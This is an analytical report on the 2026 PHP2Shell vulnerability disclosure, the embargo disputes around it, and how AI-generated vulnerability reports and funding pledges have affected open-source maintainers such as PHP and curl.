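| 13:34 | The CVE records appear |
| Between 13:40 and 14:00, depending on the account | PHP releases the patches |

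Calif deleted its video of the exploit working against real targets, but copies had already spread. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that the foundation believes the video sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit. Several supposed exploits appeared online that evening, but the foundation found none that worked. Dusch checked some of the screenshots on social media and found that the attacks succeeded only against a specially altered copy of PHP.

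The earlier release also put more pressure on people outside the core team. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that Ondřej Surý, a volunteer, prepared installable packages after the release date changed.

### Why Chainguard published early

Chainguard, like other distributors, had received the patch in advance so that its users could update when everyone else did. Instead, it published patched images about six hours before the release. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could study the fix while all other PHP users were waiting for it, and that Chainguard had disregarded weeks of work by many parties.

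Chainguard did not answer Greig's request for comment that day, but its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, soon gave his reasons on LinkedIn. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) sets out his account. Lorenc praised PHP's maintainers and apologised for adding to their stress, but he defended the decision on three grounds: Chainguard had needed very little effort to find the flaw and build an exploit, a great deal about the coming fix was already public, and several security companies in the disclosure group had confirmed that they were seeing exploits in use. He argued that the rules of coordinated disclosure allow an early release in that situation. He added that Chainguard had told the group immediately and made the images available to everyone, not just its customers.

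Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member who wrote its statement, replied that the third ground was false. He said companies had reported people probing for the flaws and trying to exploit them, but had not reported any confirmed exploit. He said the group had reviewed the embargo repeatedly as news came in, and that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team. Lorenc and Adermann disagree about whether Chainguard gave notice, and neither has said exactly who heard from it or when.

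The published evidence supports Adermann on exploitation. Several security companies recorded attempts before the release, but PHP's team knew of no working exploit at that point. Barnes, who thinks Chainguard was wrong, argues that someone is always probing, so an embargo that ended at the first probe would never last.

Lorenc's other two reasons are stronger. Chainguard had found the flaw in a night after a vague hint, and Calif's video had been public for hours before Chainguard published. An attacker might well have done the same. But these were reasons to bring everyone's release forward, which the group was already doing. By acting alone, Chainguard helped only those who installed its images that morning, while anyone could examine the fix. There is no evidence that attackers used those six hours.

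Both sides accepted that evidence of real attacks could end the embargo early. But they had not agreed on what evidence would be enough, and at least one company thought it could decide that for itself.

### Exposure, attempts and confirmed harm

Hundreds of websites were offline on 21 October because companies and governments had shut them down. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that many owners did so as a precaution before the patches came out. The flaws and the alarm about them caused real disruption, but the outages don't show that anyone had broken in.

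InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release, when the CVE numbers had not yet leaked. Cloudflare then saw traffic targeting the flaws and turned on its protection about eleven hours before the patches appeared. EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026) reports that Cloudflare had not established that any customer had been breached.

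The most detailed count comes from CrowdSec, a security company that collects attack reports from its users' servers. *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that 1,187 internet addresses sent requests aimed at the flaws in the first five days. CrowdSec's software had blocked 17 of those addresses before the CVE records appeared. From Friday to Sunday, about 130 new addresses a day sent such requests, with no sign of growth. CrowdSec concluded on 26 October that mass exploitation had not begun, since no public exploit worked reliably against an ordinary PHP installation.

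#### How many servers might stay unpatched

The much larger numbers in the news describe how many machines run PHP. The scanning service VirusTotal (2026) identified 5.1 million internet addresses, of which at least 758,000 showed an end-of-life version and 85,000 showed the newest version available before the emergency release. Greig warns that these are not counts of confirmed vulnerable systems. They also don't equal the number of websites, since many sites can share one address and a single site can use many.

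The 758,000 are about 15% of the total. A scan by another company found a far worse result. Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) counted 4.4 million PHP services and found that about 79% of those with a known version were on branches that PHP no longer supports. Both results can be right, because many servers do not reveal their version. VirusTotal's number is a minimum for the whole internet, whereas Modat's percentage applies only to servers that reveal their version. Those servers may be worse maintained than the rest, in which case 79% is too high for PHP as a whole.

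Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems may never get a patch. That is between the other two figures, but it is also an estimate of what owners and suppliers will do. PHP's own patches cover only version 8.2 and later. Site owners on older versions must either upgrade, which may break the website, or find a supplier that has adapted the fix. The fixes PHP's team helped coordinate for unsupported versions should lower the share left unpatched if site owners install them.

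#### Break-ins

Reports of actual damage are vaguer. On 30 October, Whittaker judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026) that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass website hacks. Less than a week later, the headline on Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) described an exploit that "ravages servers". By 19 November, Slashdot called the flaws widely exploited in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026).

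Neither description gives a number of victims, and "exploited" sometimes refers to attempts. But CrowdSec's count and Whittaker's judgement cover only the first days, and a reliable exploit could have appeared afterwards. The evidence indicates that the feared wave did not follow immediately, but it is not enough to rule out harm or estimate how much occurred.

### A second emergency in November

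Another PHP flaw became public two days after the October patches. PHP repeated a precaution from its 21 October advice and left the fix for its next regular release. Dusch considered the flaw minor by comparison because an attack required very specific conditions. The fix took about four weeks, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*.

PHP's November release fixed seven critical flaws that could let attackers run programs on a server. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of them existed because the October fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete. Dusch had warned of this risk.

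An incomplete fix is especially dangerous after so much publicity, because attackers know which part of the program to examine and owners who patched in October may believe they are safe. Those owners had to patch again within a month.

### OpenAI's five stages

On the day of the October release, OpenAI published a process for handling critical flaws that affect many products at once, based on its work with PHP. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the process.

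1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, judge its impact, and build and test a fix. They also have leading AI models search for ways round the fix and for related flaws.
2. Organisations that need time to protect others get an early warning. A distributor can adapt the patch for an older version, for example, and a firewall company can prepare its filters.
3. The group informs governments.
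4. When the fix and the publication plan are firm, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and goes on helping operators to install the patch.

OpenAI proposes three tests for deciding which organisations get early notice: whether an organisation can protect others, how much time it needs to act, and whether it can be trusted with sensitive information. Comparable organisations should face the same criteria, and the maintainers make the final decision. Each participant gets only what its work requires, which may be signs of an attack to look for in its records or a working exploit.

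The group should reconsider its timetable if attackers start using the flaw, if news of it leaks, if a public patch reveals it, or if a stalled repair puts users at greater risk.

### Which failures the stages would have prevented

These stages largely describe what the PHP group had just done, so following them again would not by itself prevent the same failures.

They could not have prevented the two-year delay, because the process starts when people confirm a critical flaw, and in 2024 PHP's team had only a suspicion. More researchers might have found the attack sooner, but the team also needed a way to choose between fixes that all did some damage. The PHP Foundation's reforms address this more directly. The foundation says that a serious flaw whose fix is held up by difficult trade-offs would now reach its leadership much sooner.

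The tests for early access would have done little to prevent the forum post, because they apply to organisations and this user heard the news from a personal contact. Telling each participant only what it needed to know might have kept the CVE numbers within a smaller group. Clearly labelling the information as secret could also have helped, since the user believed that sharing it helped others.

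Calif's video is a harder case because Calif had discovered the attack and built the exploit itself, and limiting what participants receive cannot keep information from the finder. A promise to prepare publicity material only in private, and to have a second person approve its publication, would suit this case better than any precaution in the five stages.

Chainguard's early release exposes a gap in the process. The three tests might have led the maintainers to exclude the company, but it had found the problem independently on Friday night, before it received the full details on Saturday. If excluded, it would have known about the flaw without having promised to keep it secret. OpenAI's reasons for reconsidering a timetable include leaks and attacks, which Lorenc cited, but those reasons call for a new discussion, and PHP's group was already having one. A future group would have to agree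 in advance who can end the embargo and on what evidence.

The first stage does address the incomplete fix. Having AI models attack a patch before its release is a sensible way to look for places the developers missed. It can't guarantee finding them all, and longer testing would have left the original flaws unpatched for longer.

The early warnings in the second stage worked best. Cloudflare had its protection in place hours before the release, and many distributors could supply the fix soon afterwards. The warnings also reduced the damage from the leak, because many sites already had some protection when attackers learned where to look.

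OpenAI expects such findings to increase sharply and said it was already working on several other significant ones. PHP's response lasted ten weeks and involved close to 100 companies and several government bodies. Lorenc says Chainguard now deals with hundreds of disclosures a day. No group could organise a response on PHP's scale for more than a small fraction of them, so maintainers will need a quick way to decide which flaws deserve one.

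### Patching other people's machines

OpenAI asked maintainers, researchers and operators how long the secret period should last, how to weigh wide early warning against the risk of leaks, and how to repair old versions that no longer get security updates. The PHP case only partly answers the second question. Early warning clearly helped, but the case doesn't show whether warning 50 companies would have helped nearly as much as warning 100.

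OpenAI's most far-reaching question is whether governments or operators should use a vulnerability to enter and patch systems that they own or are authorised to manage but have lost administrative access to. For example, a company that has lost the password to its own server would use the flaw to get in and fix it. The owner has agreed, so the main risk is that the repair goes wrong.

OpenAI also outlined a more ambitious idea, a permanent scan of the whole internet that would either warn site owners or repair their systems automatically. The idea is appealing after PHP2Shell because many of the servers on end-of-life versions probably have nobody looking after them, and criminals can use a captured server to attack others. But a scanner that acted without the owner's consent would be using the same methods as an attacker.

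The objections are practical as well as legal. PHP's developers, who knew the code better than anyone, hesitated for months because each possible fix could break something. An automatic repair could disable thousands of websites whose owners were not around to notice or undo it. An owner who did notice would have trouble telling the repair from an attack. Whoever ran the scanner would also hold a tool for breaking into much of the internet, which criminals and spies would try to steal. A warning avoids most of these dangers, but it helps only if somebody still maintains the site and reads the warning.

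## Checking the reports: the burden on maintainers

PHP's developers spent ten weeks on the October flaws after a working attack showed that the danger was real. Most reports are less certain, and in open source the volunteer who will have to write the patch often has to check the report too.

### What triage takes

Suppose someone reports that a program crashes when it opens a damaged settings file. The maintainer first tries to reproduce the crash by running the same version of the program on the same file. If it crashes, the maintainer asks who could supply such a file. If only the computer's owner can, an attacker gains nothing and the crash is an ordinary bug, but if the program accepts settings files from strangers, the crash may be a vulnerability. The maintainer then searches earlier reports for the same mistake, which another finder may have described differently, and finally sets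 a severity.

AI has made the first task easier. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, writes that reports now often include a program that triggers the problem. Producing one used to be a hard part of the finder's job but now takes a prompt or two, according to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026). Models are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity, though Stenberg adds that human finders are too.

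Severity is hard to judge from code alone because it depends on how people run the software and what an attacker must already have. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that only one of eight findings Mythos had rated critical kept that rating. The maintainers of Temporal Server scored one of the others 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Mythos rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO critical, an outside security firm rated it high, and MinIO settled on medium.

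A larger comparison by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, shows the same pattern. Among the findings for which Anthropic had published both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that high (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers may prefer a low rating that does not alarm their users, but the MinIO case suggests that this is not the whole explanation, since the outside firm also lowered the model's rating.

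The curl team takes between hours and days to check a report, but can usually fix a confirmed flaw quickly. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October, also quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

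### Why a convincing report takes longer to reject

Stenberg's slides describe an early AI-written report in which the faulty function did not exist, the crash did not happen and the debugging record was made up. A maintainer can reject a report like that by searching the code for the function's name.

A wrong report of the newer kind cites real code and may come with a program that really crashes. The mistake may be a single assumption, for example that a stranger can set a value only the owner controls. To find the mistake, the maintainer has to trace the value through the program and make sure no other route lets an outsider change it, which is nearly as much work as confirming a real flaw. Stenberg says each report now runs to hundreds of lines and often repeats itself, and he asks finders to write a short first paragraph themselves.

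Checking reports in a hurry is risky. One report that Anthropic sent to curl in November described curl's correct method as the flaw, and the change it proposed would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

### Anthropic's figures of 22 May 2026

In May, Anthropic published the results of scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. The table shows the findings at each stage, from the model's first estimate to a patch.

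| Stage | Findings | Why the number is lower than in the line above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities, by the model's estimate | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | The model rated the rest medium or low |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | Reviewers had not reached the other 4,450 |
| Real | 1,587 | Reviewers rejected 165 |
| Still high or critical after the check | 1,094 | Reviewers lowered the severity of 493 |
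| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 | Anthropic had a backlog of confirmed flaws to report |
| Patched | 75 | Maintainers had released no patch for the rest that Anthropic knew of |

The model's errors account for only two of these drops, the 165 false alarms and the 493 flaws it overrated. The drops to 1,752, 530 and 75 mostly reflect work that people had not yet done.

Reviewers confirmed that 62.4% of the findings they checked were high or critical severity. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 findings and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The projection is sound if the unchecked findings are as likely to be confirmed as the checked ones, but too high if reviewers started with the most convincing findings.

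Not all of the 530 reports come from the 1,094 confirmed flaws. Anthropic had also sent 1,129 findings to maintainers who asked for them without waiting for a review, and the model rated 175 of those high or critical. If the reports include all 175, humans had checked only about 355 of the 530.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. First, most of the 90-day disclosure periods had not ended. Second, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches and probably misses some. Third, maintainers already had more security work than they could handle, and Mythos Preview was adding to it.

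The first reason, that the 90 days had not yet passed, can explain only part of the shortfall. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects by 22 May. Garrity found that in early September, when the 90 days had passed for all of them, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches. Even if all those patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, only about 26% of the reports made by then would have led to a known patch. Some of the other reports were duplicates or minor, and maintainers may have fixed some flaws without announcing it.

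### 217 fixes or 629

Anthropic publishes two records of its open-source work, a dashboard with totals and a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. The patch information in the two records doesn't match.

| | Early September | 2 November | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Findings by the models | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Reported to maintainers | 2,298 | 5,087 | +2,789 |
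| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 | +208 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared the 217 fixes with the 37,966 findings and called the result a staggering failure. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its post ends by advertising its own products, as noted in KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis from a German AI news site. KIberblick found that VulnCheck copied the numbers correctly but partly misread them.

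Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts 37,966 distinct crashes and suspected vulnerabilities reported by Claude, before anyone had checked them. Maintainers had received only 5,087 of these, so they could not have fixed the rest. By the dashboard's count, they had patched 12.4% of those they received.

The ledger probably shows fewer fixed flaws than the dashboard, 217 against 629, because of when Anthropic reveals its findings. The dashboard counts any patch released after the report, even if the maintainer never replied. In September, Garrity could match every fixed entry in the ledger to a project, which Anthropic names only when the disclosure period ends. If the ledger marks a flaw as fixed only then, recent patches would be included in the 629 but not yet in the 217. Neither number measures how many users have installed the patches.

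The ledger and the dashboard show almost the same number of reports sent. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, says 4,866 ledger entries had been reported but not fixed. Adding the 217 fixed entries gives 5,083, compared with 5,087 on the dashboard. Poireault describes the entries as validated, but Anthropic says 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an independent check and may include false alarms.

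#### Duplicates and early patches

The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,650 between September and November. Anthropic defines a duplicate as an entry for the same bug as another of its own findings, so the increase is not a sign that outsiders were rediscovering the flaws. VulnCheck took it as evidence that other people were finding and fixing them while Anthropic withheld them.

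Anthropic says it had already reported many of these duplicates, so some maintainers had to check the same bug more than once. Removing the duplicates lowered several of the dashboard's totals between October and November. That probably explains why Anthropic spoke of nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports in October, while the November dashboard shows 3,225.

VulnCheck has better evidence for its concern in Garrity's finding that maintainers had patched 18 flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck noted in June that in one case, involving the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, the security company AISLE had supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

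VulnCheck also counted 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total at the time, and knew of attacks on two of them. It presents this low number as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but attackers also have less use for a flaw once defenders have patched it, and the purpose of looking for these flaws was to get them patched.

#### Numbers that count something else

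EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) repeated two of Anthropic's 2 November figures on 30 November: the 629 patches and the 680 projects that had received reports. The patches may be concentrated in far fewer projects, since the 202 fixes in September's ledger came from 113. The 18,000 issues in the headline were in Anthropic's own systems.

Glasswing's partners account for the largest totals. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, which summarises a Reuters story, puts the programme's findings from April to July at more than 100,000. The open-source dashboard showed only 26,153 in September, so most of the 100,000 must have come from partners searching their own software. The dashboard does not cover that work, and outsiders can't tell how many of those flaws are real or how many have been fixed.

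### How the backlog grows

If *a* reports arrive each month and maintainers deal with *c*, a backlog that starts at *B*₀ reaches

*B*(*t*) = *B*₀ + (*a* − *c*)*t*

after *t* months. In September, 2,298 reports less 421 patches left 1,877 reports without a known patch. In November, 5,087 less 629 left 4,458. Over roughly two months, 2,789 reports arrived and 208 patches came out, so *a* was about 1,395 a month and *c* about 104. The backlog grew by about 1,290 a month, with 13 new reports for every patch.

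If maintainers had patched twice as fast, the backlog would still have grown by about 1,190 a month. If Anthropic had stopped reporting in November and maintainers had kept up the same pace, they would have needed three and a half years to patch everything on the list.

Maintainers would not have to patch everything, because they can close a report by deciding that it describes no vulnerability, and the dashboard does not count that as a patch. The 4,458 is therefore better read as an upper limit on the work left than as a count of unrepaired vulnerabilities. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so it may have sent some of the 2,789 reports before September. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, which leaves about 1,450 unanswered.

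Anthropic has a growing backlog of its own. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 findings of all severities by May, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic*, and 6,376 by November. The models produced almost 15,000 new findings in that time, so the number that no outside firm had reviewed rose from about 21,100 to 31,600.

### curl's year

Stenberg estimates that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, but only a small team maintains it. For years the project paid bug bounties, which are rewards for finding vulnerabilities. AI then made it easy to produce plausible reports, and people submitted made-up vulnerabilities in the hope of being paid. Stenberg's slides describe how exhausting it was to say many times a day that a reported flaw was not real.

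curl announced the end of the bounty in late January 2026. It also moved its security reports from HackerOne, a platform that handles them for software projects, to GitHub. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, calls that move a mistake. From 1 March the project took reports through HackerOne again, but without paying for them.

The invented reports had nearly disappeared by spring. Removing the reward money may have helped, but the models were also improving. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that models found less than 20% of the vulnerabilities in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. The two changes came at about the same time, so it is unclear from curl's experience which mattered more.

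After the bounty ended, people sent more reports than before. Stenberg's *The Pressure* dates the start of the "high quality chaos" to around March. According to his weekly email of 11 April 2026, curl was by then getting reports a little more than twice as often as in 2025. His email of 5 June put the rate at more than one a day and listed thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, already a record for curl, and a week later there were eighteen.

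Most reports still did not describe a vulnerability. The table shows four batches for which Stenberg's verdicts are public.

| Batch | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All reports in the week to 11 April | 7 | 1 |
| Mythos findings, May | 5 | 1 |
| An engineer's week-long search for the security firm Trail of Bits, June | 22 | 1 by 12 June |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 |

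Stenberg wrote in an email on 12 June that the Trail of Bits engineer was working with OpenAI and presumably used its models. These batches are too small and too different to rank the models, but they show how much checking maintainers do for each flaw they confirm. About 43% of the reports to curl in 2026 described what Stenberg calls "just a bug", a real mistake that doesn't endanger users.

Some of the reports mattered a great deal. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl brought a release forward by several weeks in October because of one rather significant flaw. The same release fixed 21 less serious ones. People who dislike AI have urged Stenberg to ignore reports made with it, but by October every report curl received involved AI to some extent, so ignoring them would have left that flaw in place.

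### OSS Scanner

On 8 October Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source projects with its strongest models and sends the results to maintainers without human review. By then Anthropic had found more than 29,000 suspected flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000.

A project's core maintainers have to apply for the scans, and Anthropic favours established projects that many people depend on. An accepted project gets a first scan, a batch of reports by email, and further scans later. The reports include steps to reproduce each suspected flaw and sometimes a suggested patch. Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports or leave the programme. An unvalidated report does not start a 90-day disclosure deadline, according to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*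 (Pogorelec, 2026).

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Before launch, professional testers assessed 97 findings that an early version had made across 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough to report under Anthropic's ordinary disclosure process. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.

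#### Forty-five reports in one morning

curl joined at the end of October. On 5 November it received 45 reports of vulnerabilities, one rated medium and the rest low, plus 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg fed the 45 into curl's public issue tracker over several days to spare the team.

When VulnCheck wrote about the batch, curl had published 34 of the reports. It had concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities, had confirmed six as low severity and had not yet decided on the other nine. VulnCheck saw this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its reviewed findings were real.

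By 18 November, curl's maintainers had reached an initial verdict on all 45 reports. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) counts five low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 plain bugs, three reports that described no bug, and the one that had the problem backwards. The maintainers must have withdrawn at least one of the six early confirmations.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, but only 11% pointed to a vulnerability. The 91% is close to Anthropic's 94.2%, which also includes real flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because they involve dangers the project doesn't try to guard against. A maintainer can therefore be right to reject most of a batch as not being vulnerabilities, even when the company that sent it is right that nearly all its findings are real flaws.

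Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often classified bugs as vulnerabilities. curl had also recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so the 11% partly reflects stricter judging. When he wrote, eleven of the bugs still needed attention. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but the team usually had to work out the fix itself.

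### With or without human review

Sending reports without reviewing them first lets maintainers learn of flaws sooner. While a finding waits months for a reviewer, somebody else may discover the same flaw. Stenberg thinks other people with AI tools would probably have found curl's 45 problems anyway and reported them one by one. Maintainers also know better than an outside reviewer how people use their software. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation as saying that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Arapov said an engineer can verify a report right away when it includes a working exploit.

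KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026) objects that the service solves Anthropic's problem but solves the maintainers' only if they have the time. Anthropic can report faster by paying more reviewers, but a volunteer project can't easily find more volunteers. KIberblick runs its own small AI-assisted search and checks every finding before reporting it. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. That rate is far higher than Anthropic's 12.4%, but it covers only 15 projects, and KIberblick has an interest in showing that its method works.

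The burden depends on how long each report takes. If curl's team spent an average of four hours on each of the 45 reports, near the low end of Stenberg's range of hours to days, the batch took 180 hours, or 36 hours per confirmed vulnerability. The team also learned of 36 bugs to fix, but Stenberg notes that no user had ever run into them, which makes many of them less important than the bugs users report.

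A human check like the one Anthropic pays for might not have saved curl much of this work. The reviewers would probably have caught the four reports that described no real problem. But they might well have passed many of the 36 bugs, because they count a flaw as valid even when it falls outside what the project tries to protect against. Anthropic's usual practice of giving priority to high and critical findings would have helped, because nothing in this batch was rated above medium.

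The launch test of 97 findings did not cover low-severity reports either, though these made up nearly all of curl's batch. It included only findings rated high or critical, so it supports skipping review only for serious findings sent to projects that ask for them. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

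## Paying for faster fixes, and what the money buys

Anthropic paid for the scan that produced curl's 45 reports in November, and curl's maintainers spent their own time checking them. Much of the money for open-source security in 2026 also leaves this kind of work unfunded. The largest pledges pay for the use of AI models, but many projects don't have enough people who can judge a report, write a fix and decide whether to accept it.

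### Many users, few payers

Suppose 10,000 companies use a free software library. Repairing its worst flaws would cost $20,000 and save each company an average of $50 in expected losses. Together, the companies would save $500,000, 25 times the cost of the repair, but none of them would save enough to pay for it alone, and each can hope that another will.

More generally, if *n* companies each gain *b* from a repair that costs *c*, the repair is worthwhile when *nb* is greater than *c*, but a company acting alone will pay for it only when *b* is greater than *c*. Economists call something a public good if people can use it without paying and without leaving less for others. Private buyers tend to spend too little on such goods.

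A company that sells software can spend some of the income on fixes. An open-source project gives its code away, so its income doesn't necessarily grow as more people depend on it.

A few very large users gain enough from a fix to pay for it themselves, which helps explain why big technology companies gave much of the money in 2026. But a large user can also fix only its own copy. That may be less work than persuading the project to accept a change, and it leaves everyone else with the flaw.

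When a project can't keep up, developers who build on it take over some of its upkeep. Górny (2026), who develops Gentoo, a version of Linux, describes this in *The next circle of security hell*. One person can do only so much, and the takeover can itself become a weakness.

### Cash, credits and audits

In March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These seven funders belong to five corporate groups, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), both under the Linux Foundation, manage the money.

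AWS said the funding was meant to help projects cope with a surge of vulnerability reports produced with AI. OpenSSF (2026) described a broader purpose that included the long-term upkeep of open-source software. The funding's two managers promised to work directly with maintainers and to fit new security tools into the way projects already work. ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Foundation Announces New Funding to Bolster Open Source Security* quotes a warning that grant money alone would not solve the problem.

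Anthropic gave another $4 million in cash when it launched Project Glasswing in April. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects. Apache said its share would help fund build systems, security processes, project services and community support. A project needs all of these to release a patch, but the money is not tied to fixing particular flaws.

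Anthropic's larger pledges are credits that pay only for the use of its models, so a maintainer can't use them to hire a reviewer or take unpaid leave from a job. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced the Defender Advantage Fund, with $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. The company planned to start with a few large pilot grants. Recipients can use the credits to patch flaws in widely used projects or to automate scanning and patching in ways that others can copy. They can also try to make a project resistant to a whole class of attack, which would spare its maintainers many future reports.

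| Funder and date | Stated value | Form | Main use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven companies, March | $12.5 million | Cash | Help for projects through Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF |
| Anthropic, April | $4 million | Cash | Alpha-Omega, OpenSSF and Apache |
| Anthropic, April | Up to $100 million | Credits | Glasswing partners' use of Mythos |
| Anthropic, August | $35 million | Credits | Patching, automation and stronger designs in open source |
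| OpenAI, June | None given | Credits and subscriptions | Maintainers' use of OpenAI's models and tools |

Adding the cash and the credits together would be misleading. Anthropic values credits at the price a customer would pay, and running the models may cost it less than that. The recipient also gets something different, because $35 million in cash could employ people for years, while the same amount in credits produces model output that somebody still has to read.

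Credits can save maintainers time when they use a model to check reports. Volker Dusch, the PHP Foundation's security engineer, found that many PHP maintainers already used their own AI agents to reproduce and check reports. These maintainers can use free credits immediately.

An audit pays for expert attention for a fixed period. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German government body, funded Quarkslab's audit of PHP's core. That audit led a PHP developer to the problem that then went unfixed until October 2026. The auditor's work ends with a list of findings, and the project has to find people to do the work that follows.

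In October Anthropic launched its Cyber Mission, which combines several kinds of help, including the free OSS Scanner. It offers models, on-site engineers and research on attackers to operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic enlisted 11 firms for work on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Anthropic (2026) conceded at the launch that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

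### Six months of one engineer's time

The PHP Foundation used a grant from Alpha-Omega to create a six-month, full-time security post, which it gave to Dusch. The job was to help PHP and the many projects written in it, and to plan how to continue the work after the grant ended. The Drupal Association, which supports a website system written in PHP, received a similar grant.

In one month, Dusch and a group of volunteers talked to 35 maintainers and scanned more than 300 of the most downloaded PHP packages, according to the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering*. They passed on hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, which led to nearly 100 public fixes. The count is conservative in one respect, because when about 200 code repositories took the same fix from a shared template, Dusch counted it once.

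Dusch had not known how many projects would want help with incoming reports, and few asked for it. The reports had improved, and maintainers could check many of them with AI. They needed Dusch more for difficult cases, where the models available to them failed or refused to help test whether an attack would work. Dusch had access to models with fewer restrictions.

The engineer spent little of that first month on PHP itself, because one person could not support hundreds of packages and the language at the same time. PHP's popularity attracts people who want to try new security tools, and its complexity makes their reports harder to judge than reports about an ordinary package.

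The grant-funded post went to an existing expert, Dusch, who had managed PHP releases and took time off from a job at a software company to fill it. Hiring someone who already knows the code and its maintainers is probably the quickest way to turn money into fixes, because that person can start immediately. It works only as long as such people exist and their employers can spare them.

### Patch the Planet

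OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet in June to provide engineers as well as models. An engineer first asks a project's maintainers what kind of help they want, then searches the code using OpenAI's models. Before reporting a security finding to the maintainers, an engineer reproduces it, removes duplicates, reassesses its severity and compares it with the project's own description of the attacks it tries to prevent.

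The engineers also write and test patches in the form the maintainers prefer. The maintainers still decide which patches to accept and when to disclose a flaw. Two other security companies, HackerOne and Calif, help with checking, disclosure and further searches. OpenAI gives the projects ChatGPT Pro subscriptions, credits for its models and conditional access to its security tool.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that the company cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers for the first week. They worked on 19 projects and publicly proposed 64 code changes, 37 of which maintainers had already accepted. They also filed 51 public reports, 19 of which were closed with a fix. These totals exclude flaws reported privately.

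The 37 changes included tests, automatic checks and features that maintainers had wanted for some time, so 37 is not the number of vulnerabilities repaired. Trail of Bits suggested that its best contributions might not be bug fixes or security fixes. A new automatic check, for example, can catch a mistake that recurs after the engineer has left.

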